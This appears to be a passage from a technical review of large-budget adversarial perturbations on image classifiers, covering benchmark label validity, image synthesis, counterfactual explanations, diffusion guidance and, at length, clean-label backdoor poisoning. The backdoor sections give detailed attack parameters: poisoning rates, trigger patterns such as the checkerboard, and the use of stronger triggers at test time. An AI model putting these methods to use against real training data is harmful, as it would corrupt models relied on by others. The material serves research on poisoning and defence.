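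Standard training at 16/255 is the best defence against the gradient attack at that budget by the usual measure, four points ahead of oracle-aligned training. That lead may partly reflect wrong answers, because the measure counts "frog" as correct even when the attack has turned the picture into a deer. Under the random-search attack, where the original label is more trustworthy, the lead is only about one point. Oracle-aligned training also has 15 points more clean accuracy. Removing both substitutes raised accuracy under both attacks at 16/255 and lowered it on clean images, which fits the same explanation.

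Some of the gain comes from other parts of the method, since the version without the substitutes still had far better clean accuracy than standard training at 16/255. The method also depends on the network to label its own perturbed images. If the network classifies an image that still looks like a frog as a deer, the mixed target partly rewards the mistake. Addepalli and colleagues did not check the labels with human participants, so their experiments show a better balance between clean and robust accuracy but do not directly show better agreement with people.

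### What a robustness benchmark can measure

If some test images change class under attack, perfect robust accuracy on the original labels is the wrong goal. Bartoldson and colleagues also reached this conclusion after training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitting formulas for how robustness improves. The formulas predicted that accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality.

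They then estimated human accuracy on the same attacked test set. They assumed people would correctly label the 7,371 images the network got right, and added the raters' average number of correct answers on the rest. This gave 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit. The match is suggestive, but it relies on a long extrapolation and the answers of three people, and some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack.

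Their best network scored 73.7% under AutoAttack, a record in 2024 and about three points above the previous best results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Without the 727 invalid images, it scored 79.5%, and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.5%. So invalid images accounted for a modest part of the network's errors, and it remained well behind people on the valid ones.

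Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing invalid images from the benchmark. This corrects the score only upward, because the raters saw only images on which the network had failed. If an attack made a horse look like a dog and the network answered "horse", the benchmark would still count the answer as correct. The list of invalid images is also difficult to apply to other networks, because AutoAttack makes new perturbations for each network it tests. A horse that looks like a dog after an attack on one network may still look like a horse after an attack on another.

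The same problem can arise during training. Bartoldson and colleagues showed an image of a horse after the ten-step PGD attack used to train their network, at the same budget of 8/255. People could see the altered image as a horse, a dog or something in between, but it would keep the label "horse" in adversarial training.

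## What are large-budget perturbations on robust models used for?

A large-budget targeted attack on a robust classifier starts from an image and a chosen class, and often produces an image that looks like that class. An attacker only wants the classifier to give a wrong answer, but other people can use the same procedure to generate images.

### Making and editing images

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, built a set of image tools this way. They adversarially trained one 50-layer ResNet per dataset under ℓ2 and used PGD to raise its score for a class. To generate varied pictures from scratch, they needed a different starting point each time. They fitted a normal distribution to the training images of class y, drew a random seed x₀ from it, and solved

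$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

This is the formula for an adversarial example, with a minimum in place of the maximum and y now standing for the class the user wants. The seed supplies rough colours and layout, and PGD adds the features.

The other tools change the starting point or add a constraint. Image-to-image translation starts from a photograph. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier only to tell horses from zebras, then changed a horse photograph to raise its "zebra" score. They did the same for apples and oranges and for summer and winter scenes. Inpainting, which fills in a missing patch, adds a penalty on changes outside the patch. It needs the correct label, which the classifier can usually predict from the damaged picture.

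The table gives their ℓ2 budgets on the 0–1 scale. The last column gives the number of PGD steps times the step length, which also limits how far PGD can move an image.

| Task | Dataset | Training budget | Budget for making images | Farthest the steps can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Generation | Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 40 | 60 |
| Generation | ImageNet | 3 | 40 | 60 |
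| Translation | ImageNet | 3 | 60 | 80 |
| Translation | Horses and zebras, and the two other pairs | 5 | 60 | 40 |

In the last row, 80 steps of length 0.5 cover a distance of at most 40, so the budget of 60 has no effect. A separate demonstration on Restricted ImageNet used a budget of 300, more than twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Budgets this large hardly constrain the result, and how much of the original remains depends mostly on the starting picture and the number of steps.

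Budgets were smaller when the result had to stay faithful to the input. To sharpen low-resolution pictures, Santurkar and colleagues used a budget of 8 on Restricted ImageNet. Their results looked sharper than bicubic enlargements but were barely closer to the true high-resolution pictures, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.5, compared with 21.3 for bicubic enlargement.

The two standard measures of quality disagreed about the generated images. On ImageNet, their Inception Score was 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading generator of the time. But their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, was 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues gave a convincing explanation. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently, and these images are essentially adversarial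 examples, which transfer between classifiers. The FID is therefore the fairer measure, and it put the method well behind even in 2019. The method was interesting because a classifier with only 45% accuracy on ImageNet could produce recognisable pictures.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change in an input for a model to decide otherwise. For a loan application it might be a higher income. For an image classifier it is an edited picture. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, by Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), defines a visual counterfactual through a fixed budget. For an image x and target class t, it is the picture within the budget that the classifier most confidently assigns to t:

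$$x_{\text{cf}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} p(t \mid x')$$

This is also the definition of a targeted adversarial example. On a standard classifier, the solution is invisible noise, which correctly shows how to change the decision but doesn't help a person understand it.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) lists three requirements for a visual counterfactual: the classifier must assign the new picture to the target class with high probability, the picture must look natural, and it must stay close to the original. Choosing a budget involves a trade-off between these requirements. If the budget is too small, a robust classifier's prediction stays the same, or it changes while people still see the original object, so the picture explains little. A larger budget makes the new class visible but also permits unnecessary changes to the background and other details.

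The norm also matters. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) used an ℓ1.5 budget to confine changes to a few parts of the picture. Changing one value by 10 and changing 100 values by 1 both have an ℓ2 length of 10. Under ℓ1.5, the first still has length 10 but the second has length of about 21.5, so the budget favours concentrated changes. They got better pictures from a classifier fine-tuned to be robust under several norms than from the ℓ2-robust classifier they started with.

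These counterfactuals explain only robust classifiers. A hospital that uses a standard classifier learns little from a counterfactual for a different, robust model, and switching to a robust model usually lowers accuracy. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) raises this objection specifically for medicine, and proposes making a classifier behave robustly during the search without changing its weights. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* instead uses a diffusion model to make the images realistic, partly because images made with a robust classifier alone can contain artefacts.

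### Robust networks as a measure of distance

A robust network can also help explain a standard classifier when used only to measure how much the picture has changed. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, from January 2026, measures this distance using the internal activations of a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Noise that would fool the standard classifier barely changes these activations, so the method balances the classification loss against a distance that mainly reflects visible changes.

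The method searches among the outputs of a generator g, a GAN that turns a vector z into an image. It constructs a path of images z₀, …, z_T from the original to the counterfactual and minimises the energy

$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{N_k}\left\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\right\|_2^2$$

where h_k gives the activations of layer k and N_k is their number. Squaring makes big jumps expensive. Ten changes of size 1 add up to 10, while a single change of size 10 adds 100. The path with the least energy is a geodesic, the shortest route by this measure of distance.

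1. Encode the original image and any real image of the target class as vectors, and draw a straight line between them.
2. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the points between them for 200 steps to lower the energy.
3. Release the far end and run 300 more steps on the energy plus λ times the classification loss, multiplying λ by 5 every 50 steps.
4. During those 300 steps, periodically move the far end to the point on the path that is closest to the original and still belongs to the target class according to the classifier.

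Starting from a real member of the target class makes the search less likely to stop at an adversarial example near the original. The table compares the method with four others on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The robust perceptual distance is LPIPS computed with a robust network. The semantic margin is positive if the counterfactual is closer to training images of the target class than to those of other classes, measured in a robust network's features.

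| Method | Answer changed | Pixel ℓ2 distance | Robust perceptual distance | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss and pixel distance | 98% | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.48 |
| Classification loss only | 92% | 1.49 | 0.79 | −0.14 |
| Geometry from pixels | 96% | 1.32 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Geometry from the classifier's own features | 94% | 1.45 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Robust geodesic | 95% | 1.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

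The first method changes the classifier's answer most often and moves the pixels least, but its pictures are nearer to the wrong class. It mostly finds adversarial examples. The geodesic method is clearly better on the last two columns, but both measure distance in robust features, which is also the kind of distance the method minimises. The evaluation used different robust networks from the one that guided the search, which only partly solves this problem. The geodesic method also scores best on the ordinary versions of LPIPS and FID, with an LPIPS distance of 0.24 against 0.59 for the runner-up. (The margin of 0.74 may be too high, since another table in the paper gives 0.42 for what appears to be the same setup.) The evaluation did not include human judgements of the pictures.

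Staying close to the original still trades off against changing the class, with λ now acting as the budget. With λ fixed at 0.0001, the counterfactuals were very close to the originals, at an LPIPS distance of 0.05, but only 37% kept the target class. With λ fixed at 4, 87% kept it, but the distance was 0.51. When λ rose gradually, 95% kept it at a distance of 0.21. Much of the method's success therefore depends on the gradual increase.

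### Perceptual metrics

The same kind of distance is also useful without counterfactuals, for example to find near-copies of an image. Croce and colleagues tested this use with the robust CLIP encoders described earlier and with robust versions of DINO, an image encoder trained without labels. All were fine-tuned at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the directions of their vectors.

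The human choices between two alternatives came from two datasets. NIGHTS contains large synthetic images that differ in attributes such as pose, colour and object count, and BAPPS contains 64×64-pixel patches with various distortions. Croce and colleagues also attacked the reference image at 4/255 to reverse the encoder's choice. In the table, "matched" fine-tuning keeps the vectors of perturbed images close to the original encoder's vectors for the clean ones, and "labelled" fine-tuning uses ImageNet classes.

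| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt, original | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, robust (matched) | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, robust (labelled) | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| DINO transformer, original | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO transformer, robust (matched) | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

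Robust training raised clean accuracy on both datasets, although it lowered these CLIP models' accuracy at classifying images. The advantage on NIGHTS mostly disappears once the encoders train on human judgements from that dataset. The original ConvNeXt then scores 95.4%, and the two robust ones score 95.3% and 95.0%. Under attack, the robust ones still score over 85%, compared with 0% for the original. On BAPPS, an attacker can reverse most choices even with the robust encoders.

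Croce and colleagues also used the encoders to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. The original ConvNeXt encoder detected 91.6% of unsafe images and the robust (matched) one 92.2%. When an attacker perturbed the images at 8/255 to make them pass as safe, the original encoder's rate fell to 4.2% and the robust one's to 75.0%. This benefit of robustness does not require making large perturbations.

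### Guiding diffusion and flow models

Diffusion models have replaced robust classifiers as a way to make realistic pictures, but a classifier can still steer them. At each denoising step, classifier guidance adds the classifier's gradient to the direction the diffusion model would take anyway:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t) + s\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

Here x_t is the partly denoised image and s sets the guidance strength. The first term keeps the image natural, so the classifier only has to move it toward class y.

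In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) replaced the standard classifier used to guide a diffusion model with one trained on noisy images that they had also attacked at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, FID improved from 5.91 without guidance to 2.97 with the standard classifier and 2.85 with the robust one, so most of the improvement came from using a classifier at all. Recall, a measure of diversity, fell from 0.59 with the standard classifier to 0.56 with the robust one. In a survey on 200 pairs of images, raters favoured the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the standard classifier's in 31.5%. The individual answers were closer, at 40.4% and 32.4%, with the rest undecided.

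Some of this literature uses "robust" differently. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) uses it for classifiers trained on the noise of the diffusion process, without adversarial attacks. Classifiers without that training lost much of their accuracy on noisy images and gave unstable gradients, which the paper's method stabilizes.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* applies a robust classifier to flow models, which turn random noise into an image along a learned path. Running the path backward from real photographs gives intermediate images that lead to good results. The classifier learns to tell these from the intermediate images of ordinary generation, and its gradient then moves new images toward the good ones. On CIFAR-10, five such corrections lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the corrections became erratic. A network trained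 to estimate the direction toward more probable images worked better than the robust classifier, reaching 3.45 with a single correction and less computation.

### Recognisable changes and the model's reasons

If stripes appear on a horse as PGD raises the "zebra" score, stripes probably raise that score. People use stripes too, but that doesn't show that the classifier recognises zebras as people do. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse and zebra classifier under ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2, it seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and turning zebras into horses failed. A feature such as blue sky, or the number of bright pixels in a handwritten eight, can predict the label and survive perturbations without defining the class.

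Boreiko and colleagues used large-budget perturbations to create counterfactual images, and found ImageNet classifiers that relied on accidental patterns in their training data. A counterfactual that changes something irrelevant fails as a picture of the target class, but it helps developers find such faults.

Adding a generator or diffusion model makes the pictures harder to interpret, because a generator that produces a convincing dog will draw the whole dog, including details the classifier may not respond to. A developer can check which details matter by undoing one part of the edit at a time and seeing whether the classifier's score falls.

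## How does the budget affect clean-label backdoor poisons?

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to training images that already carry the target label. Perturbing those images first with a large budget can make them hard to learn, so the model is more likely to rely on the trigger. A larger budget makes the attack more successful, but it also makes the labels less plausible.

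### Why models ignore a trigger on easy images

The original backdoor attack succeeds on CIFAR-10 with about 75 relabelled images. Turner and colleagues tried the same trigger on images that already had the target label, and the attack mostly failed. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the target class, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes.

A model can learn to label an ordinary photograph of an airplane "airplane" without using the attacker's trigger, such as a square in the corner. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, makes this worse for the attacker. Its gradient with respect to the score of the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that class. The size is 0.01 for an image with p = 0.99 and 0.9 for an image with p = 0.1. Easy images therefore soon have little effect on the weights, and the model's association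 between the trigger and the label stays weak.

The backdoor works only if the model associates the trigger strongly with the target label, because at test time the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Suppose a model adds up the evidence for "airplane" and outputs that label if the total is positive. An ordinary airplane contributes +3, an ordinary frog contributes −3, and the trigger adds t. The table shows how large t must be for the model to fit different training images labelled "airplane".

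| Training image | Evidence from the picture | Trigger evidence t needed to fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airplane | +3 | None |
| Airplane buried in noise | 0 | Just above 0 |
| Airplane with weak frog features | −1 | Above 1 |
| Airplane with strong frog features | −3 | Above 3 |
| Frog relabelled "airplane" (original attack) | −3 | Above 3 |

The model classifies a frog with the trigger as an "airplane" at test time only if t exceeds 3. Of these images, only the relabelled frog and the airplane with strong frog features force the model to learn a trigger that strong. A perturbed airplane can therefore have the same effect on the model as a mislabelled frog. It also looks mislabelled to a person if the frog features are visible, which depends on the budget and the surrogate model.

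Later work supports the first part of this explanation, that easy images protect the model. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class without first making the images harder. It ranked the images by how hard they were for a model to classify, and the attack succeeded more often when the trigger was on the harder ones. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the same reason why clean-label attacks are difficult on text, where the words of a poisoned message already fit its label.

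Class features are also hard to remove. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) used a robust network to perturb every training image, at budgets up to 16/255. A model trained on these images still classified clean test images accurately. Turner and colleagues perturbed only a small share of the images, so their model could learn the class from the clean ones. The perturbed images probably remained hard to classify because they didn't match what the model had learned.

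### Success and label-consistency at six budgets

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry reported their experiments in a 2018 manuscript and a 2019 paper, which share most of their results. They computed perturbations with 100 PGD steps on a robust surrogate trained in the same norm as the budget, either ℓ2 or ℓ∞. They then added a 3×3 black-and-white square to each perturbed image and kept its label. For each target label, they poisoned 0.4%, 1.5%, 6%, 25% or 100% of the class (20, 75, 300, 1,250 or 5,000 images). The victim was a standard ResNet trained from random weights.

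In a 2018 manuscript, Turner and colleagues compared six budgets on one randomly chosen class, airplane. The table combines the success rates with the manuscript's descriptions of the images. Budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

| Budget | Success with 75 poisoned images | Appearance of the poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None (trigger only) | Near 0% | Original image |
| ℓ2 300 or ℓ∞ 8 | Lower than at the larger budgets | Little different from the original, even side by side |
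| ℓ2 600 or ℓ∞ 16 | Over 70% | Apparent change of class in rare cases |
| ℓ2 1200 or ℓ∞ 32 | Over 70% | Obvious distortion and frequent apparent changes of class |

The largest budgets equal those that Tsipras and colleagues used to turn CIFAR-10 images into other classes. At these budgets, many poisoned images look mislabelled, which the attack was supposed to avoid.

Turner and colleagues chose an ℓ2 budget of 300 for the rest of their experiments because every image they inspected at that budget still matched its label. With 75 poisoned images, the attack exceeded 50% success on half of the ten classes. Without perturbations, it was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images. At the lowest poisoning rate, 20 images, the perturbations helped little.

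With a smaller budget, an attacker therefore has to poison more images. *Mithridates* (2023), which studies how much poison different backdoors need, also states that clean-label attacks in general require a higher poisoning rate because they have to stay within a tight budget.

The attack had no apparent effect on clean accuracy unless it poisoned the whole airplane class. Clean accuracy was otherwise 87% without data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and flipped copies) and 92% with it. When the whole class was poisoned, every training airplane carried the trigger, and the model misclassified ordinary airplanes at test time. Airplanes are a tenth of the test set, so this lowered overall accuracy by up to 10 points.

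An attack on speech classifiers shows a similar conflict between strength and concealment. When *DRL-CLBA* (2026) removed the limit on the perturbation, one model's clean accuracy fell to 89.47%, and the distortion made the poison easier to find by manual inspection.

#### Limits of the evidence

The comparison of budgets covers only the airplane class. Airplanes may be unusual, because many of the photographs have a plain sky behind the object, and Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast images take on another class at smaller budgets. The success rates at ℓ2 300 cover all ten classes and vary a lot between them.

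Turner and colleagues looked at the 20 poisoned images that were least consistent with their labels according to a separate classifier, and saw no clear mislabelling. This check is useful because those images are the most likely to look wrong, but the researchers made the judgement themselves. They didn't ask outside raters to find the poisoned images or to label them without seeing the originals.

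A more robust surrogate might also make the labels less plausible at the same budget. Turner and colleagues built their surrogate with the public code of Mądry and colleagues. Labels seemed to stay plausible with that surrogate at an ℓ∞ budget of 8, but they may not with one as robust as the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, where the same budget changed the correct label of some images.

### Robust and standard surrogates

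Turner and colleagues used robust surrogates because large perturbations computed on them tend to make an image look like another class. If visible features of another class cause the model to rely on the trigger, a standard surrogate should give weaker poisons. They tested this in an appendix to the 2018 manuscript but left the appendix out of the 2019 paper.

At an ℓ2 budget of 300, the manuscript's plots show that the two kinds of surrogate performed about equally well across the ten classes. The manuscript also reports a large difference at bigger budgets, such as 600, but gives no plot or numbers for it. Turner and colleagues attributed this difference to the way large-budget perturbations from robust networks resemble other classes. Their explanation implies that the robust surrogate gave the stronger poisons.

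A robust surrogate helped the attacker at budgets where some labels had started to look wrong, but it helped little or not at all at the budget where all the inspected labels looked right. This makes sense if the visible features that strengthen the poison also make the label look wrong.

The difference at 600 may also be because perturbations from a robust network transfer better at large budgets. The poison works only if perturbations computed on the surrogate also make the images hard for the victim model to classify. Comparing how well the victim classified both sets of perturbed images would help separate this explanation from the effect of visible features, but Turner and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

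The 2019 paper did test transfer in another way, with an attacker who knew less about the victim model. The surrogate was a robust network of a very different design (VGG), trained on CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10. The paper reports that this attack was weaker than the main one but still much better than using the trigger alone.

### Do features of other classes strengthen the trigger?

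Descriptions of this attack differ on why the perturbation works. *Silent Killer* (2023) says it blurs or weakens the features of the target class. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, says it moves images toward other classes, making them harder to learn. In the earlier toy model, weakening the airplane features brings the evidence from +3 toward 0, while adding frog features brings it below 0, and only negative evidence forces the model to learn a strong trigger.

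#### Images from a generator

Turner and colleagues also made hard images with a GAN. They found the vectors z₁ and z₂ from which its generator G best reproduced an image of the target class and an image of another class, and generated a picture from a point between them:

$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\,z_2\big)$$

With τ = 0 the generator reproduces the original image, and a larger τ moves it toward the other class. Both versions print the two weights the other way round, but their examples follow this convention. On the deer class, values of τ below 0.2 did no better than the trigger alone, while values of 0.2 and 0.3 gave much better results when 6% of the class was poisoned. The generator's reproductions were visibly imperfect even at τ = 0, so the imperfections alone didn't make the attack work.

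The GAN images were less effective than adversarial examples, especially when the adversarial budget was large. Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN images looked blurry and had few clear features of any class, so a model could label them correctly with only a weak response to the trigger. Adversarial examples contain visible or imperceptible features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn a stronger response.

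This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features, because the two methods also differ in how much they change the image and in how hard the images are to classify. Another experiment fits the explanation less well. It blended the pixels of a target-class image with those of a real image from another class, which should add clear features of the other class. These poisons worked better than the trigger alone, though generally worse than the GAN images. But the blend also keeps much of the original airplane or deer, so the total evidence may still favour the correct label.

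#### Random noise

Gaussian noise gives a more direct test because it can make an image hard to classify without adding features of another class. Turner and colleagues added noise to images of dogs before adding the trigger, so the noise didn't affect the trigger. A little noise improved the attack, but a lot made it much less effective.

More noise did not help, so difficulty is not all that matters. Turner and colleagues concluded that very noisy images contain so little information about any class that a weak response to the trigger is enough to label them. In the toy model, these images have evidence 0.

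Another possible explanation for the result is that the model learned that heavy noise means "dog" and ignored the trigger, since only dog images received the noise. Adding the same noise to clean images of every class would remove this shortcut. Without that control, the experiment shows that making images unrecognisable is a poor way to plant a backdoor, but it doesn't show that features of a wrong class are necessary.

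#### Training loss

In a third test, Turner and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 300 and tracked the model's loss on 300 poisoned automobile images during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same perturbed images, the loss stayed high throughout training. The other classes showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the model relied on the trigger to label these images, but weaker evidence of why, because blurred images and images with features of another class should both have a high loss without the trigger. The size of the loss could help to tell them apart. A model with no information would give each of ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. A much higher loss would mean that the model was confidently choosing a wrong class. Turner and colleagues concluded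 only that the images were hard to classify without the trigger.

#### A bound on the attack's error

*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) gives a mathematical version of the idea that poisoned images should be hard. Its theorem limits how often a backdoor can fail on new images, under several conditions. One of them concerns a model g trained on clean data:

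$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_c}\left[g_c\big(x+P(x)\big)\right] \le \kappa$$

Here c is the target label, P(x) is everything the attacker adds to image x, and g_c is the probability the clean model gives to c. (The original symbol for κ is ε, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) A lower κ means the clean model is less confident in the correct label of the poisoned images, and it lowers the limit on the attack's failure rate.

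Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, used this condition to explain why existing attacks work poorly on images made by diffusion models. On a subset of ImageNet, the clean model's average confidence was 0.33 for poisoned photographs and 0.45 for poisoned generated images. On a dataset of pets, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, a difference probably too small to explain much.

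The theorem supports the view that hard images make better poisons. It doesn't show whether features of another class matter, since noise and frog features can both lower a model's confidence in "airplane". It also assumes the attacker adds P(x) to images at test time, whereas Turner and colleagues added only the trigger.

### The visibility of the trigger

In Turner and colleagues' comparison, the budgets limit the perturbation but not the trigger, a black-and-white square in the corner of the picture. The square can look suspicious even when the rest of the picture fits its label, so the researchers replaced it with a fainter one that raised or lowered the existing pixel values by a fixed amount, called the amplitude.

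On the dog class, attacks with trigger amplitudes of 16, 32 and 64 levels failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300 or more. With 300 images, success rose as the amplitude increased to 64 and changed little after that. So a fainter trigger requires more poisoned images, as does a smaller perturbation budget.

An attacker can use a stronger trigger at test time, when nobody may be inspecting the images. Turner and colleagues trained models on a faint trigger and tested them with the full one. In every case where the faint trigger had succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full trigger succeeded nearly every time. Testing only with the faint trigger can therefore greatly underestimate the strength of the backdoor.

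Data augmentation made the single-corner trigger nearly useless, because shifting and flipping the images can move or remove it. A trigger in all four corners worked better with augmentation than without it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that augmentation makes the whole classification task harder, so the model relies more on the trigger, which would be consistent with their general explanation.

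### Later attacks with stronger triggers

An attacker can also leave the class features unchanged and design a trigger that the model learns more easily. *Narcissus* optimises the trigger using only images from the target class and public images from other sources. It reports successful attacks after poisoning less than 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used no surrogate model or optimisation in *Checkerboard*. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who measured the distances between classes.) Their trigger is a faint pattern of alternately lighter and darker pixels covering the whole image. They added it to randomly chosen images of the target class, without first making those images harder.

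With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the attack succeeded 95.72% of the time when the target label was "airplane". The average over all ten target labels was 93.04%. Poisoning left clean accuracy about the same. With a single poisoned image, the success rate was 74.41%. The attack was weaker on a small vision transformer trained from scratch, where it succeeded 35.77% of the time with 20 poisoned images and 53.58% with 100. On 100 ImageNet classes it reached 83.76%, but required a budget of 16/255 and 520 poisoned images, or 40% of the target class.

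Yang and colleagues also ran earlier attacks for comparison. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10. The first column of results uses 20 poisoned images, with a perturbation limit of 10/255 for the attacks it applies to. The second uses 500 images and each earlier attack's published settings.

| Attack | Main method | 20 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Makes the images hard to classify | 0.57% | 23.12% |
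| Sinusoidal stripes | Adds a fixed striped pattern | 0.36% | 92.5% |
| *Narcissus* | Optimises the trigger | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm* | Designs the poison from the error bound | 10.18% | 93.1% |
| *Attribute Trigger* | Edits visible attributes, with no ℓ∞ limit | 34.99% | 95.12% |
| *Checkerboard* | Adds a fixed checkerboard pattern | 95.72% | 100% (at 16/255) |

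Turner and colleagues' attack did much worse in Yang and colleagues' re-run than in the original paper. The low result at 20 images is not surprising, because the attack did little at that rate in the original tests too. The 23.12% at 500 images is harder to explain, because the attack had exceeded 80% on the frog class with 300 images when Turner and colleagues used four-corner triggers and augmentation. Yang and colleagues also trained with augmentation, so a single-corner trigger would explain the difference, but other choices in the re-run might too.

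The low figure for *Narcissus* at 20 images also conflicts with the original paper's claim of success at a similar poisoning rate. The perturbation budget and the strength of the trigger at test time can both change these results greatly. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) had already found that some poisoning attacks performed differently outside their original test conditions, and it criticized inconsistent comparisons in the field. Yang and colleagues designed the attack that ranked first in their comparison and chose the budget and poisoning rate, so the size of its lead needs independent confirmation.

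#### Different patterns at the same budget

Yang and colleagues' comparison of patterns is more informative about the role of the budget. They reasoned that neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a pattern in which neighbours differ should stand out. They scored patterns mainly by the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a checkerboard, every pair of neighbours has opposite signs, so no pattern within the limit can score higher.

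The table compares patterns whose values are all +1 or −1 before scaling to the budget. They all use the same ℓ∞ budget and, apart from the effect of clipping at black and white, have the same ℓ2 length. The middle column follows from each pattern's definition.

| Pattern at 10/255, 20 poisoned images | Average squared difference between neighbours | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Random light and dark pixels | About 2 | 4.15% |
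| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | About 2 | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes | 2 | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 2 | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 4 | 95.72% |

The success rate can range from 4% to 96% even when the budget is the same under both norms. The theory correctly predicts the best pattern, but its scores for the other four are nearly equal, although their success rates range from 4% to 84%. The pattern's regularity probably matters too, because one convolutional filter can detect a repeated pattern everywhere in the image but can't do this with random pixels.

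#### Whether visible class features are necessary

The checkerboard contains no features of a wrong class, and the images beneath it are ordinary examples of the target class. So if the trigger is easy enough to learn, a clean-label backdoor doesn't need visible features of another class, a robust surrogate or even hard images. Turner and colleagues' explanation may still be right for their own attack, where the trigger was a small square that the model otherwise didn't use. But robust and standard surrogates performed equally well in that attack at ℓ2 300, which suggests that the features didn't have to be visible there either.

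The budget also affects an image's appearance differently when it is used for a fixed pattern. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 10 levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 554, close to the budget of 600 at which Turner and colleagues began to see images that looked mislabelled. A checkerboard of that size adds a faint texture, but an airplane still looks like an airplane.

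Raising the budget still strengthens the attack. With 20 images, the success rate was 37.47% at a training budget of 4/255 and 95.72% at 10/255. The larger budget also makes the texture easier to notice, though the label stays correct. The attacker can largely avoid this trade-off by keeping the training budget small and using a stronger trigger at test time. When Yang and colleagues tested the model trained at 4/255 with a trigger of 10/255, the success rate reached 95.92%.

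## How does the budget affect poisons that use no trigger?

An attacker who uses no trigger controls only the training data, so the model must learn something from the poisoned images that makes it misclassify ordinary photographs. Small adversarial perturbations can cause this because they contain patterns that also occur in clean images of other classes.

### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

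The main evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues built a training set where nearly every label looks wrong to a person.

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. For each image, pick an adversarial class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list.
3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD toward that class.
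4. Store the perturbed image with the adversarial class as its label.

The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, or about 2 levels per pixel value on both. An airplane perturbed toward "automobile" still looks like an airplane but is labeled "automobile". Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When the adversarial classes were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% for training on the original data. When they were chosen by the fixed rule, accuracy was 43.7% and 64.4%.

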